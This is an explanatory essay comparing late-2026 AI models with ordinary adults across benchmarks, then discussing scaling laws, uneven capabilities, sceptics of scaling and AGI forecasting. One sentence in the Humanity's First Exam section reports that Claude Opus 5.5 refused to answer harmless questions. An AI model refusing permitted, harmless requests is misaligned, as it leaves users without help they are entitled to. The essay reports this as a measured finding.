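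Astra's advantage is smaller by other measures. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 a game before bonuses. Training on similar puzzles may also have helped Astra, since ARC Prize believes it inflated models' scores on the two earlier versions of the benchmark. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used the correct code for the colours in its reasoning although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize does not release 110 of the 135 games to the general public.

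ARC Prize concludes that Astra has "matched and surpassed human parity" in action efficiency, and calls it a step change. It still does not call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more exploration than people even in the games it solved, but now says otherwise. The best models tend either to misunderstand a game completely or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as a person.

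### The model and the software around it

Astra's two scores came from the same model. During a game, the surrounding software sends the model a series of separate requests. ARC Prize's standard software carries over only the notes the model saved from earlier requests. The alternative uses features OpenAI provides to its customers, which also preserve the model's hidden reasoning and condense the conversation when it gets long. The choice of software affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did. Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's features and reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% with the standard software and maximum effort.

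The title of TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far (a "harness" is the software surrounding a model). The article is right that many reports, including TNW's own, had unfairly compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the standard software. But with that same software, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a huge improvement in the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what similar features did for Sol, but three times 7.8% is only about 23%.

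Better software has helped other models too. TNW reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to completing every level when it used a harness built by Nvidia. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that by December a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% with OpenAI's features.

The higher score seems fairer for comparing the model with people. The volunteers had no scratchpad, but they could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. With the standard software, the model loses its reasoning between turns and has to rely on notes. That software is still useful for comparing models with one another, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. Programming tools would be harder to justify, because the volunteers had none. When ARC Prize let Astra run code, Astra wrote its own maze solvers and planning programs for the games.

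### Easy questions, asked again and again

ARC-AGI-3 is hard for many people, but *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) was designed to test models on questions that people find easy. One of its 544 questions shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter in each word. Others involve simple sums, following instructions, or tracking a moving object.

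The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, put every question to 18 models six times. Single-try accuracy is the proportion of these attempts that were right. For consistency, they calculated the chance that a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of a family's four questions four times. If the model got cⱼ of its six attempts right on question j, and C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n, that chance is

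[C(c₁, 4) × C(c₂, 4) × C(c₃, 4) × C(c₄, 4)] / C(6, 4)⁴.

A question with six right answers scores C(6, 4)/C(6, 4) = 1. A question with five scores 5/15, so a single mistake in 24 attempts cuts the family's score from 100% to 33%.

| Model | Single-try accuracy (%) | All 16 attempts right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 |
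| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 63.0 |

The five most consistent models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% for consistency. The models differed much more in consistency than in accuracy. Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points when every attempt had to succeed, partly because Opus refused to answer harmless questions.

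A model's score may be inconsistent because it makes random mistakes or because it fails the same few questions every time. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were random, with a 97.8% chance of success on each attempt, it would get all 16 right only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It did much better than that because its mistakes were concentrated in a few questions. It answered 97.9% of the questions correctly at least once in four tries, and 97.5% correctly all four times. Its main remaining problem is therefore a small set of questions it consistently fails. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never answered correctly, and half from questions it answered correctly only sometimes. Random mistakes are arguably worse for users, who can't predict them and so can't learn to avoid them as they can with consistent failures.

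People made mistakes on these questions too. Four raters tried each original question with pen and paper but no calculator, usually taking about a minute. They got 90.8% of the questions in the final test right, so the best models beat them on a single try. Kelly and colleagues didn't test people for consistency. If people's mistakes were random, someone with 90.8% accuracy would get 16 out of 16 only about 21% of the time. People would probably do better, because someone who understands a question can usually answer it again. The models' 86% shows that they aren't yet consistent enough for work in which software has to succeed every time, but it doesn't show that they are less consistent than people.

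The choice of questions affected both the human and model scores. Kelly and colleagues kept a family of questions only if at least three of the four raters could solve its original question, which raised the human score from 80.3% to 90.8%. They also required that at least one earlier model had failed each question, so the results don't measure how often models fail at everyday questions.

### What models don't see

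Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). In another 8% of the wrong answers, a model missed a changed detail and so answered the familiar version of a riddle or accepted a false premise. An AI model assigned these causes, and a second one agreed in 84% of cases.

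Extra reasoning helped little on visual tasks. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its consistency rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual tasks. Presumably a model that has misread a picture can't correct the mistake by reasoning longer.

Even so, the best model may do as well as people on this test's visual questions. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2% for consistency on them, so its single-try accuracy must be at least 90.2%, close to the raters' 90.8% on the whole test.

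*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin et al., 2026) found a much larger gap. It tested eight models on 2,876 visual questions that three people had each answered correctly, and counted a model as right if any of its three attempts succeeded. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with 65.6%. It did well at tracing lines (84.0%) but badly at counting (27.5%).

In one picture, a speech bubble contains the made-up word "cirto", but Astra and three other models all misread it as "grito", Spanish for "shout". They seem to have reported a likely word instead of the letters shown. Another picture hides a panda in zigzag stripes. Astra answered "cat" twice and "tiger" once.

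The 65.6% figure exaggerates how far Astra is behind an ordinary adult. Su and colleagues removed questions that models found easy and kept only those that all three people got right, so the human score had to be 100%. A fourth person would surely miss some. One question is to count the rings that are exactly the same colour as a marked one, and the answer is 106. Astra guessed 56, 78 and 121, but many adults would lose count as well. The benchmark is good evidence that current models fail at some things people can see, but we can't infer much from it about how often they fail.

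### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. This is known as Moravec's paradox. He explained that natural selection has been improving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without effort and don't notice how complicated they are. Abstract reasoning is so recent that people are still bad at it, and it may seem harder than it is.

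Kelly and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Their raters did best on visual questions (84% right across all the candidates) and worst on mathematical ones (76%). The models averaged 98% on mathematical questions and 83% on visual ones. Across 19 narrower types of question, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders of difficulty.

But some of this correlation could come from how the questions were chosen. A question was included only if at least one model got it wrong. In areas where models are strong, such as arithmetic, a question must be long or fiddly to make one fail, which also makes it harder for people. In vision, where models are weak, a simple picture is enough.

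Two other results fit Moravec's explanation less well. Reading text in images was among the tasks on which models were least accurate, though people have been reading for only a few thousand years. Reading does, however, depend on a much older ability to recognise shapes. ARC-AGI-3 requires a player to explore an unfamiliar place and work out what to aim for, which animals have been doing for a very long time, yet AI scores rose from below 1% to nearly 100% in six months. The result may still be consistent with his explanation, because the designers deliberately removed most of the difficulty of seeing and moving by using a simple grid and letting players take turns.

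The paradox therefore still describes perception quite well, but it is a poor guide to which other abilities will be hard for machines. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues that it mostly reflects which problems AI researchers have found worth working on. ARC Prize suggests another pattern, that models do best where they have plenty of knowledge and an exact way to check answers. That pattern explains their success in mathematics without appealing to evolution.

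### Work at a computer

Most tests of office work don't show whether AI has reached the level of the median adult. OpenAI gives no human score for OSWorld 2.0 or AutomationBench, for example. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, but that includes partial credit, so it isn't the share of tasks that Astra finished. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that a typical task took Astra about 40 minutes, compared with 75 for the previous model. On AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work, Astra scored 41.4%, up from 18.1%.

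*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) compares AI agents with professionals rather than ordinary adults. It measures how often agents complete real freelance projects, which clients had paid for, at least as well as the professional did. The best agent did so on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November, and about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

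The best model still falls short of the professional on most projects. But the professional is a higher bar than the median adult, who has never trained for most skilled freelance work and would presumably fail nearly all of these projects. Fable 5.2 is probably far above the median adult on this kind of work.

### Memory, learning on the job and physical tasks

Models can remember far more than people within a single session. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model has to pick out the right one of eight similar passages in a long text. Astra scored 96.3% on texts of about 500,000 to a million word fragments, which no ordinary adult could do after one reading.

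Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing memories. Astra can now keep notes when its context window fills up, and can search what came before. OpenAI introduced this in Codex, its coding agent, because repeated summaries tended to lose details such as why an attempted fix had failed. By the standard of Hendrycks and colleagues, these notes are still a workaround for the lack of lasting memory.

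ARC-AGI-3 shows that Astra can learn a new game quickly, but each game is over within one session. To find out whether an AI system gets better at a job as new employees do, researchers would have to give both the same work for several months.

Models also need to recognise when they don't know something. TNW reports that on a knowledge test by the firm Artificial Analysis, Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92% for the previous model. The hallucination rate is how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly. People guess too, and without their rate on the same questions, we can't tell whether Astra does worse than an ordinary adult.

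Physical tasks are the clearest gap. The tests of general intelligence listed by the AGI Society include the coffee test, in which a machine has to go into an unfamiliar house and make coffee. Most adults could do this, but Astra is software and would need a robot to try. Some specialised machines are good at a single physical skill, such as driving, and Waymo publishes comparisons of its driverless cars' crash rates with those of human drivers. But those cars can't do unrelated physical tasks such as making coffee.

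### Axis by axis

The table compares the best models of late 2026 with the median adult. Few of these tests used a representative sample of people, so several comparisons are judgements.

| Axis | Compared with the median adult | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | above | new theorems that almost no adult could prove |
| Working out an unfamiliar game | above | ARC-AGI-3, where most people's attempts failed |
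| Easy questions, one attempt each | probably above | 96–98% for the top models, 90.8% for raters |
| Recall within one long text | above | near-perfect recall of texts too long for a person to memorise |
| Skilled freelance projects | probably above | 41.3% as good as a professional's |
| Counting and some other visual tasks | below | *HumanSightBench*, though the size of the gap is uncertain |
| Lasting memory without notes | probably below | GPT-5's zero in 2025, with no newer score |
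| Physical tasks around the house | below | the models have no bodies of their own |
| Consistency on easy questions | not measured | the raters answered each question only once |
| Everyday computer use | not measured | no human baseline from OpenAI |
| Learning a job over months | not measured | ARC-AGI-3 covers single sessions only |
| Knowing what one doesn't know | not measured | a score for models but not for people |

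## Do uneven models improve on their weak axes as compute and data grow?

The best models of late 2026 prove new theorems but still miscount objects in pictures, and they keep no lasting memory without notes. Many people expect such gaps to close as companies train models with more compute and data. That expectation could mean three different things:

- A model's average score across all axes rises with scale.
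- Its score on every axis rises with scale.
- With present methods, its score on every axis will eventually reach an ordinary adult's level.

Evidence that a model's average has risen doesn't show that its weak axes have improved, and evidence that a weak axis has improved doesn't show that it has reached an adult's level. A model that improves only at mathematics has a higher average but no better memory, and a weak axis can improve for years while staying below an adult's level.

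### The scaling law

Language models get better at predicting text as developers train them with more compute, and the improvement is regular enough to fit a formula:

L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α).

C is the training compute, in arithmetic operations, and L(C) is the model's average prediction error. L∞ is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, since nobody can always guess the next word of a text. The other term, A·C^(−α), is the reducible error, which shrinks as compute grows. A sets its size and α sets how fast it falls. The formula applies when developers increase model size and the amount of training text along with compute.

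*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to measure the error. Given the words "I really like", the model assigns a probability to the word that actually comes next, "chocolate". The error for that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so a probability of 50% gives an error of 0.69, and 10% gives 2.30. The model's error is the average over every word in a test text. Researchers call this average the log-perplexity, or the pretraining loss because it is measured after pretraining, the first stage of training, and before any reinforcement learning.

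If α is 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the reducible error by about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. A hundred times the compute cuts it by about 21%, and halving the reducible error takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. The total error falls by a smaller percentage. If L∞ is 0.5 and the reducible error is 0.4, ten times the compute lowers the total only from 0.90 to about 0.86.

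Small changes in this number can come with large changes in what a model can do. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's own measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where he argues that most AI techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had an error of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking mathematics. At these errors, the models typically gave the right next fragment of text a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

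### Smooth error, sudden skills

A model's average error can fall steadily while its performance on different axes changes by very different amounts. Suppose one fragment in 10,000 depends on counting something correctly, and a model's probability for the right number rises from 25% to 90%. The model has become much better at counting, but its average error has fallen by only about 0.0001, too little to see on a chart. The average can also fall a long way while counting does not improve.

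Small gains in accuracy on each step compound in tasks with many steps. If a proof has 50 steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole proof right with probability p⁵⁰.

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all 50 right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 60.5% |
| 99.9% | 95.1% |

A model that goes from 90% to 99% looks slightly better on one-step questions, but on the proof it goes from almost certain failure to probable success. Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, note that some researchers have reported abrupt gains at larger scale, while others think many of these come from the way tests are scored. Both can be right, because a marker who gave credit for each correct step of the proof would see a smooth improvement.

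Better prediction may also fail to improve an axis at all. A model that can't store today's conversation won't remember it tomorrow, however well it predicts text. So nobody can infer a model's profile from its average error. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart.

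### The average has risen, but not only through scale

The average over many tests has clearly risen. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an index that combines nearly 40 benchmarks. Its statistical model gives more credit for success on hard benchmarks, and treats a benchmark as hard if capable models do badly on it. Since the first reasoning models, which OpenAI released in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without that training, according to Epoch AI. The index covers only what its benchmarks test, though, and a single number can't show whether every axis is rising. For that, researchers need a separate long-run index for each axis, like the one for mathematics in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*

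It is less clear whether scale caused the rise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to about April 2024 and notes that it roughly coincided with reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's progress had each sped up once, by a factor of about two, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. This looks more like two companies adopting a similar method at different times than like the effect of steadily growing compute.

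OpenAI's chart supports the same conclusion. On Mowshowitz's reading, GPT-5.2's pretraining was barely stronger than that of GPT-4, a model nearly three years older, so OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from training after pretraining. GPT-5 was released during that period and scored 30 points more than GPT-4 on the ten axes of Hendrycks and colleagues. However, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into fragments. If the new fragments are longer, each is harder to predict, and the chart may understate the improvement in pretraining.

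Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he says that pretraining loss is good for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining but leaves out reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) and *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) report examples from the exchange, using capability scores from Anthropic's internal index.

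| Models | Pretraining loss | Capability scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o3 | roughly the same | 127 and 149 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | better for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | nearly identical | 130, 133 and 140 |

The evaluations used different settings, so a three-point gap may mean little. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is harder to explain that way. Lorica attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning, which also takes compute. Companies may have been scaling that compute, but the formula for L(C) doesn't describe its effect.

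Pretraining then became important again. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures and found that the error fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. With α at 0.05, going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 by compute alone would take at least 37 times as much compute, and more if L∞ is above zero. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw suggests a mundane explanation, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research and a stock of unused compute almost at once. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the change in slope comes from the measurement, since OpenAI used a small sample of its own code as the test text. Measurement error probably doesn't explain all of a change this large,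 but the change is a poor basis for predicting the next few years.

### How much was algorithms?

Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Radar Digital reports that Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress and thinks compute alone is not enough to judge a model's abilities. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish likewise said much of the recent gain came from better algorithms, though compute remained an important foundation.

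backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning. But it covers only "most" models, and Vladimir Nesov notes in the same thread that Anthropic's largest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. The disclosure therefore shows that a company can build very capable models without enormous training runs, but not that it built its best model that way.

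Algorithmic progress fits into the scaling law as a multiplier on compute:

L = L∞ + A·(mC)^(−α).

If a new method triples m, the model reaches the same error with a third of the compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that "algorithmic" is a slightly misleading word for such gains, because m also rises when developers find better training data.

Estimates of how fast m grows vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites research that found about threefold growth a year from 2012 to 2023. It estimates 16-fold to 60-fold growth a year from 2023 to 2025, based on how quickly later models matched earlier ones with less compute. A commenter on LessWrong objected that this result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers were widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient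 methods. That seems a good objection, because later models can easily match an inefficient model with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about sixfold growth a year. If α is 0.05, that would cut the reducible error by about 9% a year with no extra compute.

Better data may account for most of the improvement. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a public model recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on combinations of them. Over the period, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient and better recipes 3.7 times. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because a shared test of prediction error would have favoured models trained on text similar to the test text.

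Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than 10²⁶, so they could have missed some of the value of better training recipes, many of which help more in larger runs. Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, where one design saves 10% at 10²⁰ operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If a company adopts that design while enlarging its training runs, some of the efficiency gain is due to the larger scale.

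Researchers also use compute to run the experiments that lead to better methods. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. Ten times the research compute would then make progress 2.8 times as fast with the same labour. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, also assume that spending on compute leads to better algorithms, and they note that compute and the length of tasks AI can complete have both grown exponentially since 2019. Because the two have grown together, it is hard to tell how much of the growth in task length comes from compute.

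So the average has risen as companies have used more compute overall, but larger pretraining runs account for only part of the gain, and apparently little of it between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

### Why some axes improve faster

In Raschka's account, pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the surrounding software lets it apply it. A model can be weak on an axis because any of these is missing. The table gives a rough judgement of the resources available to developers.

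| Ability | Training examples | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | plentiful | known answers, or Lean |
| Programming | plentiful | the program passes its tests |
| Unfamiliar puzzles | developers can generate more | the player wins or loses |
| Counting things in pictures | many pictures, few with exact descriptions | easy if a computer drew the picture |
| Advice and tact | plentiful | no reliable one |
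| Learning a job over months | few complete records | slow, since results take months |
| Housework | little from robots | easy in simulation, slow in real homes |

The axes with the largest gains have both training examples and a way to check answers. If this explains the gains, counting should be fairly easy to improve with present methods, because a program can draw 106 rings and record the correct count. The ability to learn a job looks much harder to improve.

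Three theoretical and experimental papers from 2026 offer more precise explanations. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, imagines possible tasks as points along a line. A model knows the right answers at scattered points and has to guess between them. For a task x in a gap between known points a and b, the expected squared error is

(x − a)(b − x)/(b − a),

which is zero at either end and largest in the middle. Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing spends 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Users likewise meet a model's weaknesses more often than a simple average of its gaps would suggest.

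In Gans's model, scaling adds pylons to the bridge. Doubling them halves the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the long spans still take up 80% of the bridge. Gans concludes that scaling improves reliability without making it more even. However, a weak axis only has to reach a fixed human level, not the level of the AI's strongest axis. If any span under 3 metres is good enough, a second doubling shortens the long spans to 2 metres and makes the whole bridge safe. The model therefore supports the hope that the gaps will close, as long as new knowledge is added proportionally everywhere. Companies don't collect data this way, and can add millions of programming exercises without adding any record of someone's first six months in a job.

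Shu and Wei start from this unequal distribution. They treat training as a limited budget of changes to a model's parameters, and define the share that goes to ability i as

Eᵢ = |∇Cᵢ · g| / Σⱼ |∇Cⱼ · g|.

Here g is the slope that training follows to reduce prediction error, and ∇Cᵢ is the direction in which changing the parameters would most improve ability i. An ability that does little to reduce the error gets a small share and grows slowly. Shu and Wei prove that abilities improve unevenly when the shares are concentrated in a few of them, and predict that a larger model with the same narrow training goal will improve broadly but stay uneven. Adding a separate goal for a neglected ability should make it improve again.

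The paper reports no experiments, and it assumes that training never makes any of the relevant abilities worse, so its proof can't show that every axis rises. It measures jaggedness as the variance of the gains, which quadruples if every gain doubles, even though the profile keeps the same shape. The prediction about neglected abilities is more useful, because developers can test it.

Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, ran experiments on very small networks. In each round of a game, four weights land in five slots. A low total in slot 1 turns a hidden switch off, a high total turns it on, and a middling total leaves it unchanged. The switch affects the odds for the next round. Tsiokos trained the networks only to predict the next round's category, a task that required slot 1's total but not the others. A simple classifier given a trained network's internal state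 correctly identified slot 1's total 97–98% of the time, but the other totals only 5–10% of the time.

The networks' average error was almost zero, but on sequences constructed to test them, their probabilities were off by as much as 25 percentage points, the same error as if they had the switch the wrong way round. In another experiment, Tsiokos began with a component that computed every total exactly. A single update to improve its predictions introduced mistakes, unless Tsiokos blocked that update from reaching the component. Training can therefore damage a skill as well as fail to develop it. Tsiokos says this still has to be tested in large systems, but the result shows that low average error does not guarantee competence everywhere.

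### Weak axes from 2023 to 2026

The scores below come from tests described earlier, and the tests differ between rows. Companies publish too little about their training to show what caused each change, so the last column is partly judgement.

| Axis | Change | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4/10 for GPT-4 in 2023, 10/10 for GPT-5 in 2025, then famous open problems | reinforcement learning, with better pretraining in 2026 |
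| On-the-spot reasoning | 0/10 to 7/10 from GPT-4 to GPT-5; on ARC-AGI-3, below 1% to 62.7% in six months of 2026 | reinforcement learning, perhaps with similar puzzles as data |
| The same games with reasoning preserved | 62.7% to 99.9% for one model | surrounding software |
| Vision | 0/10 to 4/10, then 65.6% on *HumanSightBench* in 2026 | image input and image data |
| Hearing | 0/10 to 6/10 | probably sound input and data |
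| Storing memories | 0/10 to 0/10, with searchable notes by 2026 | surrounding software, for the notes |
| Guessing when it can't answer correctly | 92% to 51% between two OpenAI models of 2026 | unknown |
| Freelance projects | 2.5% to 41.3% between October 2025 and November 2026 | better models and software together |

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, no axis got worse and most got much better, but memory storage, retrieval and speed didn't improve. The claim that "every axis rises with scale" is therefore false if it means that all ten improve with each new generation of models. Pretraining error hardly changed between these two models, so the comparison is a weak test of what a much larger pretraining run would do.

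More compute per question doesn't fix every weakness either, since extra reasoning barely helped with the pictures in *Humanity's First Exam*. Vision seems to need better images and training. The largest software gain, on ARC-AGI-3, came from letting a model keep its earlier reasoning, so the gain revealed an ability the model already had.

### The sceptics of scaling

Yann LeCun has long argued that models which write one fragment at a time can't be made reliable. If each fragment has a chance e of making the answer wrong, an answer of n fragments is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at one in a thousand and 10,000 fragments, that is about 1 in 22,000. This calculation assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake, but models in 2026 wrote very long correct proofs, partly because they could test a step, notice that it failed and try another. Errors don't have to accumulate when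 a model can detect them, so his objection is strongest for tasks without good checks.

LeCun also thinks that text is a poor source of knowledge about the physical world. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the EA Forum, explains why video is harder to learn from. Words have meaning, and a model can assign a probability to each possible next word. It can't do the same for video frames because there are far too many possibilities, and a single pixel means almost nothing. LeCun proposes predicting an abstract description of what happens next, such as a car stopping at a red light, instead of every pixel. Progress on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show that models can overcome this problem, because the benchmark uses simple grids. Models are still weakest at perception and physical tasks, as one would expect if LeCun is right.

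The same post lists five other unsolved problems: planning tasks within tasks, learning continually, learning from few examples, generalising to unfamiliar cases, and reliability. According to the post, language models had made no progress on any of the six, and AGI was very unlikely within five to ten years. Its example for learning from few examples is DeepMind's AlphaStar, which had to imitate 971,000 human games of StarCraft II, about 18 years of continuous play, and then practise against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years to reach a high level.

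The claim of "no progress" was too strong even at the time. A commenter cited the performance of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. The post's author replied that AI had shown a little generalisation for years, and still showed only a little. The author thought benchmarks often overstate understanding. Image models recognised objects in ordinary positions 99.6% of the time, but only 67.1% in unusual positions, such as a chair turned upside down.

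Since that exchange, models have learned unfamiliar games in about as few moves as people and have completed many freelance projects, which require planning. They have improved at both planning and learning from few examples. The point about examples still partly holds, because a model that learns a game quickly has already had far more training than a person could fit into a lifetime.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2023 that if language models disappointed economically, which he didn't expect, the most likely reason would be reliability. The scaling law shows why this worry was reasonable. If mistakes on a task fell at the same rate as reducible error, with α at 0.05, cutting them to a tenth would take 10²⁰ times the compute, which no company could afford. But models have improved much faster than this through training in which their answers are checked and by correcting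 their own work, neither of which the formula covers. The most consistent model on *Humanity's First Exam* got all 16 attempts right about 92% of the time. That is impressive, but far below the 99.999% that the EA Forum post mentions for jobs such as driving.

In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever raised a deeper objection, that models generalise much worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes superb at it. Another student practises for only 100 hours and also does very well, and he expects the second to have the better career. A year later, AI has solved mathematical problems whose answers nobody knew, so it can do more than repeat its practice. This doesn't answer Sutskever's objection, though, because models have practised mathematics extensively, as the first student practised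 programming. Their quick learning of new games is better evidence against him, even if they had practised on similar puzzles.

Patel's own objection, from 2025, is that models don't learn on the job. He imagines teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after their first mistake and writing instructions for the next one. No set of instructions would produce a good player. People become useful at work by noticing small failures and adjusting to them, but a user can't give a model months of such experience in a prompt.

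Memory has improved since then, but mainly through longer context windows and better notes, which are improved versions of the instructions in Patel's example. These may be enough for more jobs than he expected, but probably not for skills that people can't put into words. Companies could test this by giving the same work to an agent with six months of its own notes and to a fresh copy of the same model. If the agent with notes did no better at the parts nobody can write down, more notes probably wouldn't help, and raising memory to an adult's level would take a method that changes the model itself as it works.

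## How does the choice of milestone change a forecast?

People who agree about how fast AI is improving can still give dates for AGI that are decades apart, because they disagree about which shortcomings AI must overcome to count as AGI.

### Ten axes and one date

Suppose each of ten axes has an 80% chance of reaching some bar by a given year. If the axes are independent, the chance that all ten reach it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If they are perfectly correlated, so that either all ten reach it or none does, the chance is 80%. If the definition requires only eight of the ten, the chance with independent axes is 68%.

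Two forecasters who answer 11% and 80% may agree that the definition requires all ten to pass, but disagree about whether the ten will progress together.

The effect on dates is just as large. Let the chance that one axis has reached the bar within t years be

1 − 2^(−t/10).

Each of the ten axes then has an even chance of reaching the required level within ten years and, if it doesn't, an even chance in the ten years after that. If the axes are independent, the median wait for all ten is 39 years, the value of t at which (1 − 2^(−t/10))¹⁰ equals 1/2.

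| What the definition requires | Median wait with independent axes |
|---|---|
| any one of the ten axes | 1 year |
| one particular axis | 10 years |
| any eight of the ten | about 20 years |
| all ten | 39 years |

If the axes moved together, all four waits would be ten years.

### Three surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led three large surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first, which 352 researchers answered in 2016. The second, the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022), had 738 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third, which 2,778 people answered in October 2023. In early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still treated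 the 2023 survey as the latest large one.

Each respondent gave three points for a milestone, such as the years by which it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%.

Two of the questions are about all the work people do. High-level machine intelligence arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is much more demanding than the older definition, which required a typical human's level in most professions. Full automation of labour arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

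| Survey | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
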